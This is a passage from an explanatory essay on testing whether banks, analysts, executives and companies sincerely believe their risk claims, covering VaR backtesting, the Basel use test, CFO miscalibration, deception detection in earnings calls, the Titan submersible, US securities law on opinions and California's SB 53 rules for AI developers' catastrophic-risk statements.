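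This forecast is much easier to check than a PD, because a bank learns its trading result every day. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count how often a bank's losses exceeded its one-day figure over the past 250 trading days. An accurate 99% limit should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability is about 0.020% for exactly ten breaches and about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, for ten or more.

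The table compares an accurate limit with one so low that losses exceed it on 3% of days. The colours are the Committee's names for the three ranges.

| Breaches in 250 days | Accurate limit (1% of days) | Limit too low (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 89% | 13% |
| 5 to 9 (yellow) | 11% | 65% |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.025% | 22% |

Ten or more breaches are therefore almost 900 times as likely with the second limit as with the first. But a bank with the second limit has about a 1 in 8 chance of staying in the green zone for a year. If daily results follow a normal distribution, understating value at risk by only about a fifth produces that limit.

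The penalty for being caught was also fairly mild. A bank had to hold about three times its ten-day value at risk as capital, rising to four times in the red zone. Suppose the true figure is $100 million and the bank reports $80 million. While it stays in the green zone, it holds $240 million, which is $60 million less than an honest bank. If it enters the red zone and still reports $80 million, it must hold $320 million, which is $20 million more than an honest bank. Supervisors could also demand more information or ban the model, but a bank desperate for capital today might well underreport anyway.

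Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks understate their risk. They counted breaches, which are days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its reported value at risk, using 497 bank-quarters of disclosures by 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the 0.63 expected if value at risk were reported accurately. However, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's ratio of equity to assets was followed by about 1.17 extra breaches in the next quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to understating value at risk by about 20%.

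A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, not have more breaches, so greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the result. The study also allowed for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. The main remaining explanation is a bad model. A bank that misunderstood mortgage risk in 2007 could have lost money, which reduced its equity, and then kept breaching its limit because the model was still wrong. Banks averaged 0.09 breaches per quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a period when bad models failed. Breaches also cluster in turbulent markets, so an honest bank's chance of having ten in a year is higher than the 1 in 4,000 given above.

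Begley and colleagues tried to separate bad models from bad incentives by using the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with up to three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it is careful. A bank with four to eight will probably be in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Banks with four to eight breaches averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to jump at exactly this boundary. But they had only 24 observations on the yellow side, and banks with more past breaches probably had worse models on average. It is hard to rule out that worse models explain the gap, even among banks close to the boundary, where the averages were 2.48 and 0.50.

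Other evidence suggests how a bank could understate its risk without falsifying anything. Banks can choose how many years of market data to use and how to simulate losses, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible on its own, as Merck's choices about which deaths to count were. Motivated belief could produce the same pattern as deliberate understatement, as in the drug trials, and breaches show that a figure was wrong but not which explanation is right.

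### The use test

The designers of Basel II expected that banks might produce one set of estimates for the regulator and keep another for themselves, so they added a use test. It required the estimates that set a bank's capital to play "an essential role" in the bank's own decisions too. The Basel Committee explained in *The IRB Use Test* (2006) that a bank has an incentive to minimise estimates that serve only to set its capital. If it also uses them to approve loans and set limits, a figure that is too low will lead it to make bad loans. The test thus tries to make understating risk costly for the bank, and it could in principle apply to AI developers' risk estimates.

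Banks had to prove that they complied. Supervisors looked for the estimates in planning, lending decisions and internal reports. They could ask a bank to explain why it did not use the estimates for some purpose, and they expected evidence that staff had challenged the figures. One warning sign was a regulatory estimate based on worse data than the bank used for its own purposes. In Germany, a bank also had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before it could use that model to set its capital.

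The guidance made it easy to comply only on paper. An "essential" role did not have to be the main one, and failing in one area did not mean failing overall. A bank could print the regulatory PD in every loan file and monthly report while its loan officers set prices with a different model. The rule explicitly allowed different estimates for pricing if the bank documented the difference and showed it was reasonable. The higher interest rates on the German loans are what one would expect if banks did this, but they do not prove it.

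The exception has a legitimate basis, because the regulatory PD covers one year and the price has to cover the whole life of the loan. But a supervisor can convert the one-year PD to the loan's term. A PD of 0.5% a year implies about a 2.5% chance of default over five years if the risk stays constant. If the bank's pricing model uses 8% for the same five years, the different time periods cannot account for the gap, and the bank should have to explain it.

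Even a strict use test would not detect motivated belief, because a bank that has convinced itself that a low estimate is right will use it everywhere.

### Limits on internal models

Later reforms relied less on judging whether banks meant what they reported, and more on limiting how much banks could save by reporting low estimates. The Basel Committee first proposed to ban internal models for shareholdings and for loans to other banks and to companies with assets above €50 billion, as Central Banking reported in *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*. The Committee said that "not all credit risk exposures are capable of being modelled" reliably enough, as quoted in Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB*. This argument is about accuracy, so it would hold even if every bank were sincere.

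The Committee's December 2017 package let banks keep using internal models for many loans. According to Behn and colleagues, it raised the minimum probability of default that a bank may use, gave banks less freedom in how they estimate risk, and added an output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total requirement below the standard approach's figure. Botsford Associates' *Basel IV*, a consultancy's summary, shows the floor rising in steps from 50% to 72.5% of that figure by 2028. Countries have adopted the package at different speeds, and US agencies were still proposing changes to their capital rules in March 2026, according to a Columbia Law School blog. The use test remains in place, and the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) still includes guidance on it.

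The German data give a rough idea of what the floor could do. For the safest-looking quarter of loans, the reported PDs implied capital of only €1.90 per €100 of unsecured lending, while the actual default rate implied €6.10. At the standard charge of €8, a floor of 72.5% comes to €5.80. A bank that held only such loans would therefore have nearly enough capital, whatever it reported. It would also gain nothing by understating its PDs further once it had reached the floor, so its reports might become more honest. But a bank whose loans really were as safe as it reported would have to hold the same €5.80.

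## Inferring what financial insiders believed from their actions and words

A bank that underprices a risky loan loses money, so its interest rates are some evidence of what its staff believe about borrowers. Individual finance professionals leave similar evidence. A mortgage trader who expects house prices to crash has good reason not to buy a second home. An analyst who doubts a company may still recommend its shares to the public while giving professionals a gloomier forecast. Outsiders can often observe this evidence without a leaked memo or a lawsuit.

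### Analysts who address two audiences

Analysts at banks and brokerage firms publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, as well as forecasts of its profits. Small investors tend to follow the recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to the forecasts. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar used this difference to separate strategic optimism from sincere optimism. An analyst who sincerely thinks too highly of a company should be too optimistic in both, whereas one who only wants small investors to buy the shares has a reason to inflate the recommendation but not the forecast.

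*The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) summarises a 2014 finding by Malmendier and Shanthikumar that some analysts issued a relatively high recommendation and a relatively low earnings forecast for the same company on the same day. Because the two came out on the same day, the analyst had no time to change their mind in between.

A single mismatch between an analyst's recommendation and forecast is little evidence of insincerity. The analyst might sincerely expect weak profits this year and still think the shares are cheap because the company has a promising new product. As with the drug trials, mismatches that consistently run in one direction are stronger evidence, so repeatedly pairing high recommendations with low forecasts is harder to explain as sincere.

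An analyst's forecast may not be their real opinion either, because company managers like to beat expectations and a low forecast can please them. Li and Xing found that analysts who used the two-tongue strategy forecast less accurately for the companies concerned. If these analysts had distorted only their recommendations, their forecasts should have been just as accurate, so some of them probably shaded both. The strategy also seems to have helped their careers, because analysts who used it one year were more likely to keep their position at the same firm or avoid a demotion.

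Analysts' private advice may be closer to what they believe than their public recommendations are. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier research showing that analysts give useful information to a small circle of fund managers through social networks. Outsiders cannot hear those conversations, but they could check whether an analyst's fund manager contacts sell shares that the analyst publicly recommends buying.

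### Mortgage professionals' own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them to investors (securitisation). House prices across 20 large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later concluded that the staff who created and traded these bonds had seen the crash coming and kept selling. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking up what those staff did with their own homes.

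"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" sampled 400 mid-level securitisation managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their property dealings through public records. It compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so comparing the managers with them helps to separate the effect of beliefs about housing from that of a large bonus.

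Someone who foresaw the crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The securitisation staff did neither. The table shows their transactions in 2005, near the peak, and how much they gained or lost by trading from 2000 to 2010, compared with keeping the homes they started with.

| Group | Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners | Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners | Effect of trading on returns, in percentage points |
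|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation staff | 12.1 | 2.4 | −3.8 |
| Equity analysts | 7.0 | 4.4 | −2.0 |
| Lawyers | 8.2 | 6.0 | −2.0 |

After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the gap in purchases between the securitisation staff and the analysts was about 7 per 100 homeowners and statistically significant. The gap with the lawyers was about half as large and not significant. The evidence that these staff were no more cautious than other people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more reckless.

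Cheng and colleagues checked several ways someone could have expected a crash and still bought a home. The staff do not appear to have passed the risk to their lenders by borrowing more, since their typical mortgage was about 80% of the price throughout, much like everyone else's. They did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They also did not buy unusually modest homes for their income, as people who expected to lose their bonuses might have done. They sold slightly more homes than the analysts did in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales seem to have come mainly from people who lost their jobs.

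The 161 staff who worked for issuers of mortgage bonds lost about 7 percentage points of return by trading, while the 239 who worked for investors lost less than 2. If the issuers' staff had known that the bonds were bad and the market was going to collapse, they should have done better. Their losses look more like the result of motivated belief, similar to the Munich experiment in which people who expected to persuade others became more confident themselves. However, the staff were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so optimists may simply have preferred to work in sales.

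Some of the staff may have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. Cheng and colleagues could not rule this out, but they point out that betting against house prices was difficult and expensive.

A more serious limitation is that the study tested beliefs about house prices in general, while the staff made claims to customers about particular bonds. Many of those bonds depended on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. A trader could sincerely expect house prices to keep rising and still know that a given bond contained terrible loans. Emails from later lawsuits suggest that some did, because staff involved in issuing such products called them garbage. An outsider who judges a public claim by someone's private choices therefore has to check that both depend on the same risk.

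### Finance chiefs who were too sure

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked executives how sure they were of their stock market forecasts. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they surveyed finance executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), at US companies in many industries. Each executive gave a best guess for the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The range between the two figures should contain the actual return 80% of the time.

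Across 13,346 forecasts, the executives' ranges contained the actual return 36.3% of the time. Returns fell below the range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time, when well-calibrated ranges would have missed 10% of the time on each side. If the executives had simply been optimistic, most of the misses would have been returns below the range. They were instead too sure of their forecasts in both directions, which psychologists call miscalibration.

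The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a normal distribution with that historical spread, a 14.5-point range centred on the average would contain about 34% of them. The narrow ranges are therefore enough to explain nearly all of the failure, even if the best guesses were unbiased.

The respondents had little reason to bluff. No CFO can do much to move the S&P 500, and only about half chose to give their names. The evidence is mostly against the narrow ranges being the result of carelessness, although respondents had no particular reason to try hard. CFOs who gave relatively narrow ranges in one survey tended to do so again in a later one, and they were also too sure about the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more, although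 the researchers do not claim that overconfidence caused this. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result either, since CFOs who did badly on a question about compound growth were no more overconfident than the rest.

Only 5% to 8% of those invited answered each survey, though the researchers found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. All the CFOs surveyed in a given quarter were asked to forecast the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods. After allowing for the overlap, the shortfall from 80% is still more than five times its standard error.

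Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual CFOs over 12 years to see whether they learned. The CFOs' best estimates were right on average, but their ranges stayed far too narrow. According to figures quoted in the trade magazine Benefits Canada, a CFO whose range had missed the actual result widened the next one by about 7.5 percentage points, but would have needed to add another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even the CFOs with the longest track records never became well calibrated.

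One would expect this slow adjustment from people who believe their own ranges. It is also discouraging for anyone relying on expert judgement about rare accidents, because a CFO learns within a year whether the range was wrong, while someone who puts the chance of a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 may never find out. Even if that person is sincere, an outsider should probably assume that the true uncertainty is wider than the stated range.

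### Strategic at work, sincere in private

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts exaggerated strategically, while the studies of home purchases and CFO forecasts found mostly sincere error. These results are compatible because the studies looked at different situations. Analysts write recommendations for customers, and an exaggerated one can bring in business. A mortgage trader who buys an overpriced house misleads nobody else and loses their own money. If people keep making an error when nobody stands to gain from it, the error is probably sincere.

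The same person can also be strategic about one thing and sincerely wrong about another. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the AIG subsidiary that insured mortgage bonds, told investors it was hard to imagine a reasonable scenario in which the company would lose even $1 on those contracts. A year later, losses on them helped push AIG into a government rescue. The home-purchase study makes it more plausible that Cassano meant what he said, since people close to the mortgage market were putting their own money into housing. But the study didn't examine his dealings, and he may have chosen his words for their effect on investors while believing most of what they implied.

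For safety claims, then, the most useful evidence comes from occasions when the people responsible had nothing to gain by sounding confident. Estimates that engineers write down privately before a launch are better evidence of belief than the figure in the brochure. But the CFO surveys suggest that such estimates can be honest and still much too confident.

### Looking for lies in the wording

Private estimates and property records take effort to collect, so it would be easier if dishonest confidence sounded different from sincere confidence. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) looked for such differences in earnings calls, where executives present quarterly results and answer investors' questions. They started with 29,663 transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct that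 quarter's accounts and there were signs of a serious problem. They then trained a statistical model to predict the label from the kinds of words that CEOs and CFOs used.

Deceptive CEOs and CFOs referred more often to general knowledge and less often to shareholder value, and used fewer mildly positive words. Deceptive CEOs also used more extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words expressing anxiety. Deceptive CFOs used more negations and extremely negative words, but not more extremely positive ones.

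To test whether these patterns were real, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on nine-tenths of the calls and tested it on the remaining tenth, where it did 6% to 16% better than a random guess. This was at least as good as the models that look for manipulation in the accounts themselves, which suggests that the problem is hard. Larcker and Zakolyukina call their results exploratory and did not expect high accuracy from a first attempt.

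Most calls are not deceptive, so even a decent test produces mostly false alarms. On a generous reading, a gain of 16% means the model correctly classifies 66% of deceptive calls and 66% of truthful calls, compared with 50% of each for a coin toss. Under the study's strictest definition, which requires enforcement action by the US securities regulator, 1.60% of the CEO calls were deceptive. At that rate, 10,000 calls would include 160 deceptive and 9,840 truthful ones. The model would flag about 106 of the deceptive calls (0.66 × 160) and about 3,346 of the truthful ones (0.34 × 9,840), so only about 3% of the flagged calls would be deceptive.

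The table repeats the calculation for looser definitions and for a gain of 6%.

| What counts as deceptive | Share of CEO calls | False alarms among flagged calls, 16% gain | False alarms among flagged calls, 6% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with a warning sign, such as a late filing or a change of auditor | 13.56% | 77% | 83% |
| Correction with signs of an irregularity, such as an investigation or a class action | 7.90% | 86% | 90% |
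| Correction followed by enforcement action | 1.60% | 97% | 98% |

The better version of the test flags deceptive calls about 1.9 times as often as truthful ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.66 / 0.34). For a flagged call to be as likely as not to be deceptive under the strictest definition, that ratio would have to be about 62. A weak signal is a poor basis for accusing one company of lying, but an investor can still profit from it by spreading bets over many companies. Shares in the companies whose CFOs sounded most deceptive underperformed by 4% to 11% a year after adjusting for common risk factors.

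The labels are also a poor guide to sincerity. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that CEOs and CFOs know when their accounts are false, so they labelled an executive who sincerely repeated a subordinate's false figures as deceptive. They also labelled uncaught liars as truthful. The model may partly have learned how executives talk when their company is in trouble, whether or not they are lying.

Psychological theories also differ on what a lie should sound like. A lie invented on the spot may be vague and brief, while a rehearsed one may be fluent and specific. Investor relations consultants told the researchers that executives sometimes rehearse extensively for these calls.

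Language models should do better than word counts because they can consider the meaning of an answer. *CEOs beware* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports a study in which language models helped analysts infer when executives were being less than forthcoming. Evasion is easier to detect than lying, because it is visible in the transcript and a false answer may not be. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models struggled with a harder test in 2026, which required them to combine a company's figures, the way it presented them, later corrections to its accounts and known types of fraud. Stronger models will probably do better, especially if they can check what an executive says against other documents.

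According to the trade article *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, executives already choose their words knowing that investors' software will analyse them. An executive with access to a similar language model could revise drafts until the model flags nothing suspicious.

Tests of wording work even less well on written safety reports. Larcker and Zakolyukina chose to study earnings calls partly because several people, probably not including executives, write and edit a company's formal filings. A published risk assessment usually goes through a similar process, so its tone reveals little about what any one person believes.

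### Staking one's life on a claim

People can claim confidence they don't have, so an outsider might look for those who risk something on their claims. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, risked his life. His company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible he designed and piloted. In June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

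After a two-year investigation, the U.S. Coast Guard's Marine Board published a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). The board's chair called the deaths preventable (Michigan Public, 2025). The board found that OceanGate's processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection were all inadequate. According to PortNews, nobody had certified the carbon-fibre hull, the company had not investigated structural anomalies from earlier dives, and its workplace culture suppressed safety concerns. OceanGate had also left Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter to save money, which damaged the hull, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

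Rush would hardly have boarded Titan if he had expected it to implode. His presence is therefore very strong evidence against the simplest form of disbelief, in which a company's head sells a product they know is likely to kill its users. It is much stronger evidence than a mortgage trader's purchase of a second home, because the trader can sell the house or offset the risk with another investment.

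His willingness to board the submersible is less informative about how safe he thought it was. Some people accept substantial risks for adventure, fame or the survival of their company. If a pilot would accept a 1% chance of dying on a dive, then boarding shows only that the pilot puts the risk below 1%. The same person could tell customers that the risk is 1 in 100,000 while privately thinking it is 1 in 500. Repeated dives are a stricter test, since 30 dives at a 1% risk each carry about a 26% chance of death. Even so, a founder may sincerely think a risk is worth taking when a passenger, with less to gain, would refuse it.

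Personal exposure also doesn't show whether a belief is well founded or motivated. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, writes that people repeatedly warned Rush that the vessel was dangerous. He had put his company and his reputation into the design, so he had a strong motive to believe the warnings were wrong. A person in that position can board with complete confidence, which may reassure others who know less. The investigating board concluded that Rush was negligent, but he could still have been sincere, because people can be negligent by failing to check something they honestly believe.

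OceanGate had not submitted Titan to an independent review, although such reviews are standard practice for submersibles. Rush's willingness to dive suggests that he was so sure of the design that he saw no need for one, even though refusing outside review usually counts against a company's sincerity. A passenger who watched him climb aboard could reasonably infer that he expected to come back, but would have had to ask who outside the company had examined the hull to find out whether he was right.

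## When the law treats an insincere opinion as a false statement

Outsiders who suspect that a company doubts its own assurance can usually only guess, based on what the company does. A court can order the company to hand over emails and can question its managers under oath. But somebody first has to show that the assurance could be illegal, which is harder if the company phrased it as an opinion, such as "we believe the product is safe". US securities law, which protects investors, has detailed rules on when an opinion counts as a false statement.

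### A price the directors called high

In 1986 a holding company that owned 85% of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the roughly 2,000 remaining shareholders. According to Case Briefs Co's *Virginia Bankshares, Inc v. Sandberg*, an outside firm called $42 a share a fair price, and the directors approved it. The directors told the minority shareholders it was a "high" value. One of those shareholders, Doris Sandberg, sued. Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, records that a jury awarded her another $18 a share, so the jury thought the shares were worth about $60.

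In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the directors' argument that "high" was only an opinion and so could not be false. It reasoned that a director who calls a price high makes a claim about the shares and about their own belief, and that evidence can disprove both. But the case summary in vLex's *Virginia Bankshares, Inc v. Sandberg* adds that a director's disbelief alone is not enough without proof that the statement also misled people about the shares. Sandberg still lost her award. The Court found that the misleading statement had not caused her loss, because the majority owner could have approved the merger without the minority's votes.

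Because of this limit, a manager who publishes a failure rate without believing it would not be liable if the rate turned out to be correct. The Court thought that such cases were rare and seldom hurt anyone, and that punishing an "unclean heart" would encourage vexatious lawsuits.

### What "we believe" implies

Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing home residents and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires, in which it said "we believe" that its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements and misleading omissions in registration statements. Buyers suing under section 11 don't have to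 prove an intent to deceive, and the funds expressly declined to allege one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains when an insincere opinion can lead to liability. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, imagined a chief executive who says "I believe" her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has just launched a sharper one without her knowledge, her statement is still true because it only reports her belief. If she knows a rival's television is sharper, her statement is false.

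An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. If the chief executive adds that her televisions are the sharpest because they use a patented technology, and no such technology exists, the company is liable even if she believes it does.

Kagan's most important addition is that a sincere opinion can mislead investors by what it leaves out. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made a serious legal inquiry, so the statement can mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. The table assumes that the opinion matters to investors.

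| State of mind behind the opinion | The opinion proves | Liable under section 11? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Wrong | Yes, for a false statement |
| Disbelief | Right | No |
| Belief, with the basis an investor would expect | Wrong | No |
| Belief, without that basis and without admitting it | Wrong | Yes, for a misleading omission |

The Court didn't discuss speakers who have no view either way. Its reasoning should cover them as well as speakers who disbelieve what they say, because neither group holds the belief it states.

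A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. In Kagan's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer objects. The company may leave out the objection, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Courts have to consider the status and expertise of whoever objected, so a company that left out a warning from someone like Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's leading expert on the shuttle's seals, would have a weaker defence.

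A precise opinion also implies more checking than a vague one. Kagan notes that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than "enough supply on hand to meet demand". By the same reasoning, a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies that somebody calculated it, while "the risk is very low" implies much less analysis.

### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority that an insincere opinion can be a false statement, but thought it read too much into ordinary opinions. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. In his view, a company that honestly considered its inquiry adequate would not mislead anyone, even if a court later found the inquiry too thin. He also said directors might reasonably base a view about legal compliance on industry practice or past experience.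 He feared that investors who could not show that an opinion was insincere would complain about the research behind it instead.

The majority replied that a company knows far more about its own business than an investor does, and that section 11 imposes liability even without intent to deceive. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. Those courts had to consider, among other things, a lawyer's warning that one contract carried "a heightened risk".

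The disagreement matters most for motivated belief. Managers who persuade themselves that a cursory check is enough could be liable under the majority's rule but not under Scalia's. The majority's rule is more useful to someone judging a safety claim, since an outsider cannot know what the speaker regards as enough. But Scalia had reason to worry about hindsight, because after an accident almost any investigation that missed the cause looks inadequate.

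### A regulator's doubts about a drug

The drug company Genzyme tested Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis treatment, mainly in single-blind trials, in which either the patients or the researchers know who is getting which drug. The FDA preferred double-blind trials, in which neither group knows, and told Genzyme about its concerns as early as 2002, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Applies Omnicare to Affirm Dismissal of Securities Fraud Actions*.

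Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011 and paid Genzyme's shareholders partly in securities that would pay more if the FDA approved Lemtrada by March 31, 2014. Midpage's *Tongue v. Sanofi* notes that the offering materials incorporated documents projecting a 90% probability of approval. The materials did not disclose the FDA's concerns. The law firm Hunton's *Applying Omnicare* recounts that the securities lost more than half their value when the agency published those concerns in November 2013. The FDA then rejected the drug. It later approved Lemtrada without another trial, but only after the deadline had passed.

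Investors sued, and the trial court dismissed the case because they had not adequately alleged that the company's opinions were both wrong and insincere, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Omnicare* (2016). In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York reconsidered the claims under the new *Omnicare* rule and reached the same result. It accepted that investors would have wanted to know about the FDA's comments, but held that a company does not have to disclose information merely because it weighs against the company's opinion.

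This ruling is consistent with Kagan's warning about a company that knows the government disagrees with it, because the FDA had not concluded that the drug would fail. It had let the trials go ahead and indicated that a very large benefit might overcome the weakness in their design. The court also thought that sophisticated investors would know that companies and the FDA discuss trial design, and Sanofi had disclosed that the trials were single-blind.

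The decision is a reasonable reading of *Omnicare*, but it shows how much a sincere company can leave out. An investor trying to judge the 90% figure would have learned more from the FDA's comments than from the figure. The figure wasn't obviously wrong, because the FDA did eventually approve the drug, though too late for these investors.

### Proving a company's state of mind

Section 11 applies only to registration statements, so it does not cover press releases or interviews. Investors usually challenge those under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires them to prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness about the truth. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* discusses how difficult it is to use *Omnicare* in these cases. Investors might show that an opinion lacked the basis it implied and still lose because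 the speaker did not realise this. Motivated belief is therefore a good defence to many fraud claims, unless it amounts to recklessness.

Investors also have to produce much of their evidence early. Since 1995, a private lawsuit of this kind has had to set out facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Until they pass this test, investors generally cannot demand the company's internal documents, which are the best evidence of insincerity. Government agencies don't have this problem, because they can issue subpoenas before they sue.

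It is also unclear whose beliefs determine whether a company's opinion is sincere. Kagan's examples mostly involve one chief executive, but a dozen lawyers and managers may have worked on a real "we believe" statement. Some federal courts look at the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, and refuse to combine what different employees knew. Under this approach, a company may avoid liability if the only person who knew the bad news had no part in preparing the statement. Companies therefore have some reason to keep their spokespeople ignorant. Feynman similarly suspected that NASA's leaders preferred not to hear the details.

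Other courts allow exceptions for claims so extreme that somebody senior must have known they were false. In 2008 Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Few safety claims are that easy to check. A manager who approved a risk of 1 in 100,000 could plausibly say that nobody had mentioned a worse figure.

### The puffery defence

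A company that didn't mean what it said can still argue that its statement was puffery. This is the legal term for promotional talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town.

Standard and Poor's (S&P), which rates how likely bonds are to default, tried this defence after the financial crisis. The US Department of Justice sued it in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage investments. Ratings are opinions, and it would have been hard to prove that S&P disbelieved thousands of them. The department instead concentrated on what S&P had told the public about how it produced its ratings, including claims that they were objective and that its business relationships did not influence them.

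S&P replied that these assurances were puffery. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument in 2012, in a lawsuit by shareholders of S&P's parent company. But in July 2013 David Carter, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the government's case. He distinguished general praise from S&P's specific descriptions of its policies for managing conflicts of interest. He was also troubled by the argument's implication that investors and regulators should not have relied on anything S&P had told them about its objectivity.

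S&P settled the case before trial in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that it had decided when to test and introduce updates to a rating model partly according to how they would affect its business with the issuers who paid for ratings.

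The admission is good evidence against S&P's claim to be objective, but it doesn't show that analysts disbelieved the ratings. An analyst could sincerely trust the current model while a less convenient replacement awaited approval. We learn more about the assurances from the puffery defence, because S&P was in effect asking the court to treat them as statements no reasonable investor would rely on.

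### California's rule for AI developers

Securities law mainly protects investors, so people who might be harmed by a technology usually cannot sue under it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies more directly to safety claims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

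According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping to create a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

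The rule does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believes a false claim can still be liable if the claim was unreasonable, so the law as written covers motivated belief. This is closer to the *Omnicare* majority's position than to Scalia's. However, the law does not define "reasonable", and experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a developer could probably find a respectable expert to defend almost any estimate.

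Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The prohibition covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers amended the bill to add the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. S&P's settlement was 1,375 times the new maximum. For a company that stands to gain far more than $1 million by launching a model early, the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably a greater deterrent than the penalty.

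Some less prominent provisions could make it easier to detect insincerity. A developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, but an investigator could compare them with the developer's public risk claims, as researchers did with the drug trials.

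In September 2026, California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over a security incident. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that his office is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

### New York, Europe and Congress

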